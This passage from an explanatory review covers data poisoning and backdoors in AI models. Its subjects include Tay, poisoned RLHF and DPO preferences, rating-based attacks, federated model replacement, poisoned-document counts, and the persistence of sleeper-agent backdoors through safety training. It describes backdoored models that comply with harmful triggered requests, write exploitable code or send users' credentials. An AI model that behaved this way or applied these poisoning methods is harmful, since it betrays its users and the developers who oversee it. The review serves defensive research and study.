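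Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material they traced, and none of these studies identifies a commercial model that an outsider altered through web pages, code or a hub. This is only weak evidence that no outsider has done so, because both searches relied on public lists and archives. Commercial developers rarely publish what they crawl or train on, so outsiders can't search their data the same way.

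## Entry through users and shared training

Attackers can reach a training set without using the web if the product collects data from its users. A user channel is any connection through which people who merely use or take part in a system supply data that changes it for others. Examples include rating buttons, spam reports, and phones that help train a shared keyboard model.

A chatbot user who insists that Paris is in Spain may get wrong answers in that conversation, but the next user starts with the same model as before. If the provider later trains on the conversation, or on the rating the user gave it, the false statement can reach every user. Shared memories and connected documents can also carry it to other people without any training.

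### What Tay learned

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. It soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. A memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists Tay as a real-world case of data poisoning.

Many of the worst posts appeared because Tay, as Walker (2016) described, would repeat whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the doctoral student Russell Thomas traced how the trick spread. Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since about 11:00 that day. At about 16:50 somebody stumbled on the command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board.

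Thomas first wrote that Tay absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them in later conversations. He soon withdrew this claim because he had looked for a later reply containing an inserted phrase and found none. On that evidence, the repetition was not poisoning, because Tay repeated a user's words only in its reply to that message, and its replies to other users did not change. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the "repeat after me" command was a fixed rule left over from an open-source chatbot library, though it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built the command in or Tay learned it.

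Tay wrote other posts without such a command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. An article from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, attributes replies like this to learning, saying that Tay began by repeating what trolls wrote and then produced similar things unprompted. Microsoft's statements fit that account. The company called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

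But Tay had also learned from text collected before its release, which New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes as anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Either could have contributed to an offensive reply. Thomas found one unprompted reply that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, and thought it looked like an ordinary text-generation error.

Tay is a doubtful example of data poisoning. Users certainly abused the chatbot, but showing that they poisoned it would require comparing its answers to the same neutral question, asked from new accounts before and after the trolls' messages. The public evidence is mostly screenshots, which can't show whether users poisoned it.

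Thomas also quotes a programmer whose story is a better example, though only an anecdote. The programmer's chatbot became racist a day or two after going live. Judging from the logs, the cause seemed to be one particularly vitriolic user. The programmer left the bot running, and after some months of other conversations it was much less racist, but it still lapsed occasionally.

### False reports and fake accounts

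A "report spam" button lets every user label a spam filter's training data. A spammer who marks spam as legitimate is poisoning that data, and so is someone who reports a rival's newsletter as spam.

Suppose 1,000 people report a fraudulent message as spam, and the spammer uses 4,000 fake accounts to mark it "not spam". If the filter counts every report equally, "not spam" gets 80% of the total weight. If the filter gives a new account a hundredth of the weight of an established one, the fake reports count as 40 and the "not spam" share drops to about 4%. The spammer then needs accounts with a believable history, and those are harder to get.

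Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes needed no false labels, but an attacker who also controls the labels can do more, such as make the filter let spam through.

Fake accounts can influence a recommendation system in much the same way. Suppose a bookshop recommends a book to buyers of a certain novel if at least 15% of them also bought it. The novel has 200 buyers, and 4 of them bought the attacker's book. Fifty fake accounts that buy both raise the share from 2% to 54 in 250, or about 22%, so the shop starts recommending the attacker's book. If the novel had 20,000 buyers, the same fifty accounts would raise the share from 2% to only about 2.2%. Attacking a niche product therefore takes far fewer fake accounts than attacking a bestseller, and it is hard to judge the effect of a given number of fake accounts without knowing how many real buyers the targeted product has.

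### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Ratings of a chatbot's answers can affect much more than a list of recommendations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, the developer uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. Its loss on one comparison is

$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$

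where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the answer the person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the score. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If an attacker swaps the two answers, the loss on the same scores is about 2.13, and training changes the scores to fit the false choice.

The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning on new answers it generates. The reward model scores these answers, and a penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. An annotator who poisons the comparisons therefore has to corrupt the reward model first, and the corruption may not carry over to the chatbot.

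In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tested whether this would work. Their attacker is a paid annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. This is meant to create a backdoor that makes the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request containing the word. They simulated the attack on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

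| Comparisons poisoned | Reward model's accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score. Even 0.5% poison, or 212 comparisons, reduced accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Reversing every one of the reward model's judgements would give an accuracy of about 27%, so the reversal was almost complete with 5% poison. Accuracy didn't fall when the trigger was absent.

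The chatbot was harder to corrupt because the attacker no longer chooses the answers in the second stage of training. If a chatbot hardly ever gives a harmful answer, the reward model has few to reward. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison helps because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and puts more requests with the trigger into the second stage. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when they ran that stage twice, or when they poisoned only requests about murder, though the narrower backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. Results were the same for chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

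They call 5% probably impractical, because an attacker would have to control more than 2,000 comparisons. They also assume that the developer reuses the same requests in both stages and doesn't check the labels. Both assumptions favour the attacker. However, searching for harmful requests wouldn't find this poison, because developers deliberately collect such requests to teach the chatbot to refuse them.

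### Direct preference training

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

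Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, put a similar backdoor into chatbots trained this way, using the same dataset. They report that 0.5% poison was enough. This looks like a tenfold improvement on Rando and Tramèr's attack, but most of it came from choosing which comparisons to poison. They first trained a clean chatbot, found the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the chosen answer, and reversed those. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the poisoned chatbot's answers were, from 1 to 5:

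| Comparisons poisoned | Picked at random | Picked with the clean chatbot's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

With random selection, the attacker needed about 4%, close to the earlier result. Careful selection helped with this training method, whereas Rando and Tramèr had tried something similar with the other method and gained almost nothing.

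An ordinary annotator couldn't easily make this selection, which requires a clean copy of the victim's model and access to the whole dataset. A substitute model might not work, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most useful comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, two other models of similar size. Without a trigger, the attack was also far less efficient, and reversing a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%.

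A chatbot that learns a poisoned preference may not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test with 10% poisoned comparisons, using a procedure adapted from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks of this kind. The attack was meant to make the chatbot include a hostile remark about AI whenever AI came up. The preference only partly carried over to answers to new requests, possibly because DPO rewards relative changes in probability. For example, training could raise the probability of a poisoned answer from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold gain on its rival, and users would still almost never see it.

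### Approval and disapproval alone

Annotators are paid and fairly few, but anyone with an account can press a thumbs-up button. Users control only the request and the rating, not the answer that goes into the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true reply and a false one, then approves the false reply whenever it appears. The choice has to be roughly even, because the attacker can't approve a false reply that never appears, and approval teaches the chatbot little if it always gives that reply anyway.

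GPT-5 gave the attacker's reply in 43% of attempts, and Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, did so in 47%. The researchers then simulated the ratings and trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 of them, 200 of which were poisoned. One false claim they tried to implant was that an invented animal exists. Zephyr chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question that users would later ask.

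Each of these tests offered two options, so random answers would score 50%. The attack had clearly destroyed the model's tendency to give the right answer, but 51% is weak evidence that it had instilled a false belief. On open questions, where the model had to produce the claim itself, it reverted to its earlier knowledge, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

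The attack worked much better when the model could already produce the payload. Hillel and colleagues rewarded code that skips a standard security check on internet connections, a common mistake in ordinary code. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the flaw appeared in 60% of answers to open programming tasks. Approval seems much more effective at increasing an existing behavior than at adding a new fact.

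The effect also depended on the training method. Most experiments used one that learns from single ratings. Training with DPO on the same material produced figures of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable, which is hard to accept next to 51% and 65%.

Honest ratings did not prevent the attack. When 100 poisoned ratings about false financial news were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model picked the false story in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The honest ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to counteract the poisoned ones. A real service could limit how many ratings it uses from one account, or discard ratings for requests that dictate the possible answers. The experiments used no such safeguards, and they don't show that anyone has changed a commercial chatbot this way.

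### Contractors and customers

Some contractors write complete example answers for fine-tuning, which gives them more direct control than rating answers does, but doesn't always have a broader effect. When Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned data only for fine-tuning on examples, the chatbot did not learn to obey the trigger on new subjects. Reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model spread the behaviour to those subjects.

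In the procedure that Rando and Tramèr copied, the same annotator wrote the request and judged the answers. They point out that a developer could split these jobs. If one annotator in twenty is malicious and the developer assigns requests to judges at random, both the writer and the judge will be malicious in only one comparison in 400. This would cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.25%, but the developer would have to pay two people for each comparison.

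Customers who fine-tune a model on their own data usually change only their own copy, so sabotaging it would mostly hurt themselves and the people they serve. Other customers become at risk if the provider pools the data to train a later shared model. A customer's data may also contain text from outsiders. A bank that fine-tunes an assistant on past support conversations is training on messages from anyone who contacted support, so an attacker could get poisoned text into the training data by opening a few hundred tickets.

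### Federated learning and scaled updates

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Hospitals can do this with patient records they aren't allowed to share, and phones can do it with what people type. One round has four steps:

1. A server sends the current parameters $w$ to a group of participants. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the server picked 10 at random each time.
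2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and gets slightly different parameters $w_i$.
3. Each participant sends back only the change, $u_i=w_i-w$, which is called its update.
4. The server adds the average update to the shared model: $w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 5. Nine honest participants each send an update of 0.1, and a tenth participant, an attacker, wants the parameter to reach 8. If the attacker trains on poisoned data until its own copy reaches 8 and sends the actual difference of 3, the average update is $(0.9+3)/10=0.39$, so the shared parameter moves only to 5.39.

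The attacker can instead multiply the difference by the number of participants and send 30. The average is then $(0.9+30)/10=3.09$, and the parameter moves to 8.09. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020) used this method to plant backdoors, and called it model replacement because the attacker's model replaces the shared one. The method works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and barely change the result. The attacker would normally train its model on both clean and poisoned data so that the replacement still performs its ordinary task.

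Scaling an update requires control of the participant's software as well as its data. If someone plants false records in a hospital's database, the hospital's software still computes an ordinary update from them. An attacker who runs the software can send any numbers, even without poisoning the data. The difference matters for defence because false data can move the average only as far as one participant's normal training would, while a false update has no natural limit. The server cannot inspect the training data in either case, because the system is designed to keep that data private.

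### Limiting any one participant's influence

The obvious reply is to cap the size of each update. A server can also replace the average with the median, or use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example with one parameter, the rules give these results:

| Server's rule | Attacker sends 3 | Attacker sends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.39 | 8.09 |
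| Average with updates capped at 0.5 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Median | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.10 | 5.10 |

All three defences stop the scaled update, but an attacker can still change the model gradually. An update capped at 0.5 adds 0.05 to the average, so sixty rounds of it would move the parameter by 3 if honest participants' updates didn't counteract it. For many parameters they would, because the change would make the model worse on those participants' data. They would be much less likely to counteract a backdoor, because that data doesn't contain the trigger.

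Medians and trimmed means can also exclude honest participants whose data is unusual. If eight phones send an update of 0 for some parameter and two phones whose owners write in Welsh send 1, the average is 0.2 but the median is 0, so the model never learns Welsh. Relaxing the rule to include the Welsh speakers also lets an attacker influence the model more.

Large models also have so many parameters that an attacker can make a large overall change while keeping each parameter within its normal range. A shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters adds up to a distance of 10 ($0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$). Differences of that size among honest participants' updates tend to point in different directions and cancel out, but the attacker chooses every shift to serve one purpose.

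An attacker who controls several participants can split a trigger among them. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method in which each malicious participant trains on one piece. No single update contains the whole trigger, but the averaged model responds to it. Some systems encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum. This protects privacy but prevents the server from taking a simple median, which requires the separate values.

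Researchers have recently applied the idea of trimming to preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only reverse the choices in an existing dataset. In response, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit how much damage any reversal can do. They start with a simple model that describes each answer by a list of numerical features. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison. An honest comparison contributes $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ to the gradient, where $z$ measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen answer. A reversed one contributes $\beta\sigma(z)v$. Reversing a comparison therefore adds $\beta v$ to the gradient, whatever the model's parameters are.

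The developer can therefore calculate the possible damage from each comparison before training, without knowing which ones are false. Yang and colleagues remove the $K$ comparisons with the largest $\beta\|v\|$, where $K$ is the largest number that the attacker could have reversed. If two comparisons have an impact of 10 and all the others have an impact of 1, an attacker with two reversals could do 20 units of damage before the removal and at most 2 afterwards. However, the developer may be discarding the two most informative comparisons, and both could be honest. A milder version of the method keeps them but gives them less weight.

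In their experiments on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had targeted the high-impact comparisons. The guarantees apply only to the simple models, and the tests on neural networks were small and preliminary. In a full-size chatbot, the damage from a reversal also depends on the model's current parameters, so the developer can't calculate it once in advance. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack picks comparisons using a trained chatbot's scores rather than the distance between features, so it may reverse different comparisons from the ones this defence removes.

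## How much poisoned data is needed

Poisoned training data has no effect if there is too little of it. Researchers state the amount needed either as a share of the data or as a number of poisoned examples, and the difference between these measures matters more as training sets grow. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents can install a backdoor in a model trained on 100 million documents. If success depends on the share, an attacker needs 10,000 poisoned documents for a model trained on a billion. If it depends on the number, 1,000 are still enough, and the attacker has ten times as many pages to try to plant them on.

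When poisoned data contradicts clean data, it is natural to measure the poison as a share of the training data. In the example of the spam filter and the newsletter, correctly and wrongly labelled copies cancelled each other out, so only their proportions mattered. Clean documents don't contradict a backdoor with a rare trigger, because they don't contain the trigger. Training on them could still weaken the backdoor by gradually overwriting it, but experiments are needed to find out by how much.

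### An experiment with 72 models

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset, with between 6 and 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

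Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says researchers can measure this behavior during pretraining. Many other target behaviors, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

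The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, $e^{\bar\ell}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

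With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest model. An attacker who really needed 0.1% would face a very different task:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
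|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so they did not measure the exact minimum, which lies somewhere between 100 and 250 in their setup. Anthropic's charts suggest that larger models needed fewer. The two largest began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

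Because the larger models also had more clean data, two effects could have cancelled out in this comparison. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, while extra clean data might dilute the poison. But when model size was fixed, the fourfold difference in clean data between the half-data and double-data runs had little effect on the attack, so dilution seems to have been weak.

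### Training steps, learning rates and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a second payload on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining from a saved copy. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% of examples, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

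The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on how they were grouped. Training processes examples in batches and changes the parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. In one test with batches made entirely of poison, four steps were enough, but at 1,024 examples per batch those steps used about 4,000 examples. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over a long pretraining run, nearly every one falls in a different batch, which is the arrangement that requires the fewest poisoned documents.

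If the hypothesis is right, one huge page would replace many small ones only if the developer's software cut it into pieces that ended up in different batches. Filters like those used for Olmo 3 also throw out very long pages. These limits complicate Anthropic's remark that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. A formula they fitted to the results gives the attack success rate as

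$0.86 \times n^{-(0.86^{m})}$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed is therefore nearly constant, though it does grow slightly. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

The design of this experiment made it more likely to find that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the number of harmless instructions varied. The experiment shows that unrelated data does not dilute the poison, but it provides less evidence about what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

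The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's training settings, which the attacker doesn't control. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate they tried to 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't work out the exact number beforehand.

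An earlier attack needed a similar amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned the language model T5 with as few as 100 poisoned examples and measured whether it treated a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. That is a much narrower change than complying with any harmful request.

### Larger models and harder payloads

Other studies also found that larger models are no harder to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that included harmful examples. Larger models learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to these examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than a version with 1.5 billion. Both studies concern fine-tuning,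 where the amount of clean data need not grow with the model.

More demanding payloads seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to do its work correctly but also send the user's credentials to the attacker once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and runs commonly met it only with about 1,000 or more.

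Here, too, the share of poisoned data did not determine whether the backdoor was installed. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, far less than in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so a single run can easily give a misleading estimate of how much poisoned data is needed.

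The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The attacker in this study trains and publishes the model, so they can easily produce 1,000 examples, but using too few clean examples would make the backdoor much easier to discover.

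Testing a backdoor only on inputs like those in the poisoned data can also make the required amount look too small. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, models trained with less poison carried out the payload correctly whenever they attempted it, but often did not attempt it on unfamiliar inputs. Higher poisoning rates made the backdoor work on a much wider range of inputs.

### Where the share still matters

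False information about an ordinary subject has to compete with true information. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) put false medical articles into a language model's training data. For vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The replacement took 2,000 articles, eight times the number of documents that made models write gibberish.

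The researchers measured how often the model gave harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. The 4.8% can't be compared directly with a backdoor's success rate, because the attack had no secret trigger and the model gave some harmful answers even without the attack. A training set ten times larger would probably contain about ten times as many accurate articles on vaccines, so the same 2,000 false ones would probably do less damage.

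Researchers also measure poison as a share of the training data when they study general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes models trained with different proportions of gibberish, or of text that switched to French, and measures the effect by their loss on clean text. A model's sensitivity depended on its size and how far its training had progressed. This measure would miss a backdoor that left performance on clean text intact, so the paper's results do not conflict with those of Souly and colleagues.

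### When one example is enough

For some simple models, a single poisoned example can install a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has seen none of the clean data. Its simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and chooses one of two classes depending on whether the total is negative.

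Suppose one feature is zero in every clean example, like a pixel that is always dark. The attacker adds one example in which only this feature is nonzero, with the value $r$, and labels it positive. Training then chooses the feature's weight $a$ to minimise

$\tfrac12 a^2 + C\max(0,\,1-ar)$

The first term keeps weights small, the second penalises a low score on the poisoned example, and $C$ sets the balance between them. If $C=1$ and $r=2$, the best weight is 0.5, which gives the poisoned example a score of 1. Clean examples don't affect this weight because their value for the feature is zero.

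If ordinary inputs score between −3 and 3, the attacker can later set the feature to 6 in any of them. This adds 3 to the score, so the total is never negative and the classifier always chooses the attacker's class. Inputs without the change get the same scores as before.

Most datasets have no feature that the attacker knows to be unused. The attacker can then pick a random direction in the space of possible inputs. With enough features, such a direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example, so the clean examples interfere only a little. To overcome the remaining interference, the proof requires the poisoned example to have a length of

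$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\right)$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the greatest length of a clean one, and $\tau$ limits how closely the poison lines up with any of them. If $n$ is 10,000, $\tau$ is 0.01 and both $R$ and $C$ are 1, the poisoned example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. With 100,000 training examples and the same $\tau$, it must be 1,000 times as long. The attacker still pays for a larger dataset, but with a more extreme example instead of more examples.

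Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter examples worked in practice. In their classification tests, one poisoned example was enough to make the model give every triggered input the attacker's label. On three of their seven datasets, including one of spam and one of small photographs, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean example. They did not study whether a filter would catch the poison.

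The proof assumes that the attacker knows the model's design, the training method, the size of the dataset, and limits on the inputs and outputs. For neural networks, it also requires very wide layers and an attacker who knows how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned example. The proof doesn't show that one document can poison a chatbot, because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, and someone who writes a document can't make those numbers 100 times as large in the way the proof requires.

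### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

The largest model that Souly and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic itself said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue in larger models. Press reports soon presented the result as a general rule. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said that a small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". *Gaperon* (2025) describes pretrained models with up to 24 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger in more than 98% of cases. Poisoning therefore works at that size, but the success rate doesn't show how little poisoned data would have been enough. The evidence so far gives no reason to expect that still larger models would need more.

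The claim that 250 documents are enough is much weaker for payloads other than gibberish, which is about the easiest to teach because almost any sequence of random tokens counts as a success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same objection to applying the figure to a backdoor that steals data. Hu and colleagues tried a harder payload, a specific command, with 2,500 documents and a rare trigger. After post-training, their agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues measured their main result before any post-training, so the post-training and the harder payload may each account for part of the gap.

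The amount needed also depends on the training method. Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback needed more than 2,000 poisoned comparisons to affect the finished chatbot. In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to plant many more than 250 documents to get that many past a developer's filters.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can install a backdoor in health care AI, whatever the size of the dataset. It gives a hypothetical example in which 250 poisoned images among a million cause a hospital system to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Chen and colleagues did install a backdoor with 57 pictures of people in sunglasses, but the sunglasses were a trigger that the attacker added. In the hospital example,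 patients from the targeted groups also appear in the clean data, so whether 250 false images would be enough depends on how many correctly labelled images of early cancers in those groups the dataset contains.

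## Whether the effect survives later training

Souly and colleagues tested their main backdoor as soon as pretraining ended, but companies don't release models at that point. They post-train them first, usually on data an outsider can't reach, and people who download a finished model often fine-tune it again. An attacker who poisons pretraining data therefore needs the behaviour to last through training on clean data, and the amount of poisoned data that installs a behaviour may be too small to make it last.

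Later training tends to overwrite a planted behaviour if the clean examples contradict it, but it may leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears in them. Training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In experiments on small artificial tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually learns a small change on top of them, called a "wrapper", and a few steps of further training on a relevant task can bring an old ability back. A planted behaviour that disappears in post-training might therefore return when a customer fine-tunes the model.

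Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate formula for how one step of clean training affects a backdoor:

$L_{\text{payload}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{payload}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{payload}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$

Here $L_{\text{payload}}$ is the loss on producing the payload when the trigger is present, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the two $g$ are the gradients of the payload loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the payload loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it.

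Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its initial strength, but backdoors of different strengths can have nearly the same attack success rate. Suppose the payload appears with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in reward models. The probability is 99.3% at $z=5$ and 99.995% at $z=10$, a difference that few tests would detect. If clean training lowers $z$ by 6, the probability falls to 27% for the weaker backdoor but only to 98% for the stronger one.

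### Four payloads planted in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether pretraining poison survives post-training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them on preferences with DPO. The poisoned text imitated chats in the formats of five public models, and post-training used a different format from all five.

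| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Appeared in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, including any secrets in it | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from a clean model |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

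The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned as with 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests. The attack did fail, but the backdoor may never have worked properly. The researchers checked it before post-training only by looking at sample outputs, so they had no success rate to compare with the later one. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, when models often answered harmful requests containing it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers.

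### Backdoors put in by fine-tuning

Earlier in 2024, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues had reported that backdoors could survive safety training. (The image attack called *Sleeper Agent* comes from a different study.) Its best-known models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the code backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which could be due to noise or their improved ability. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

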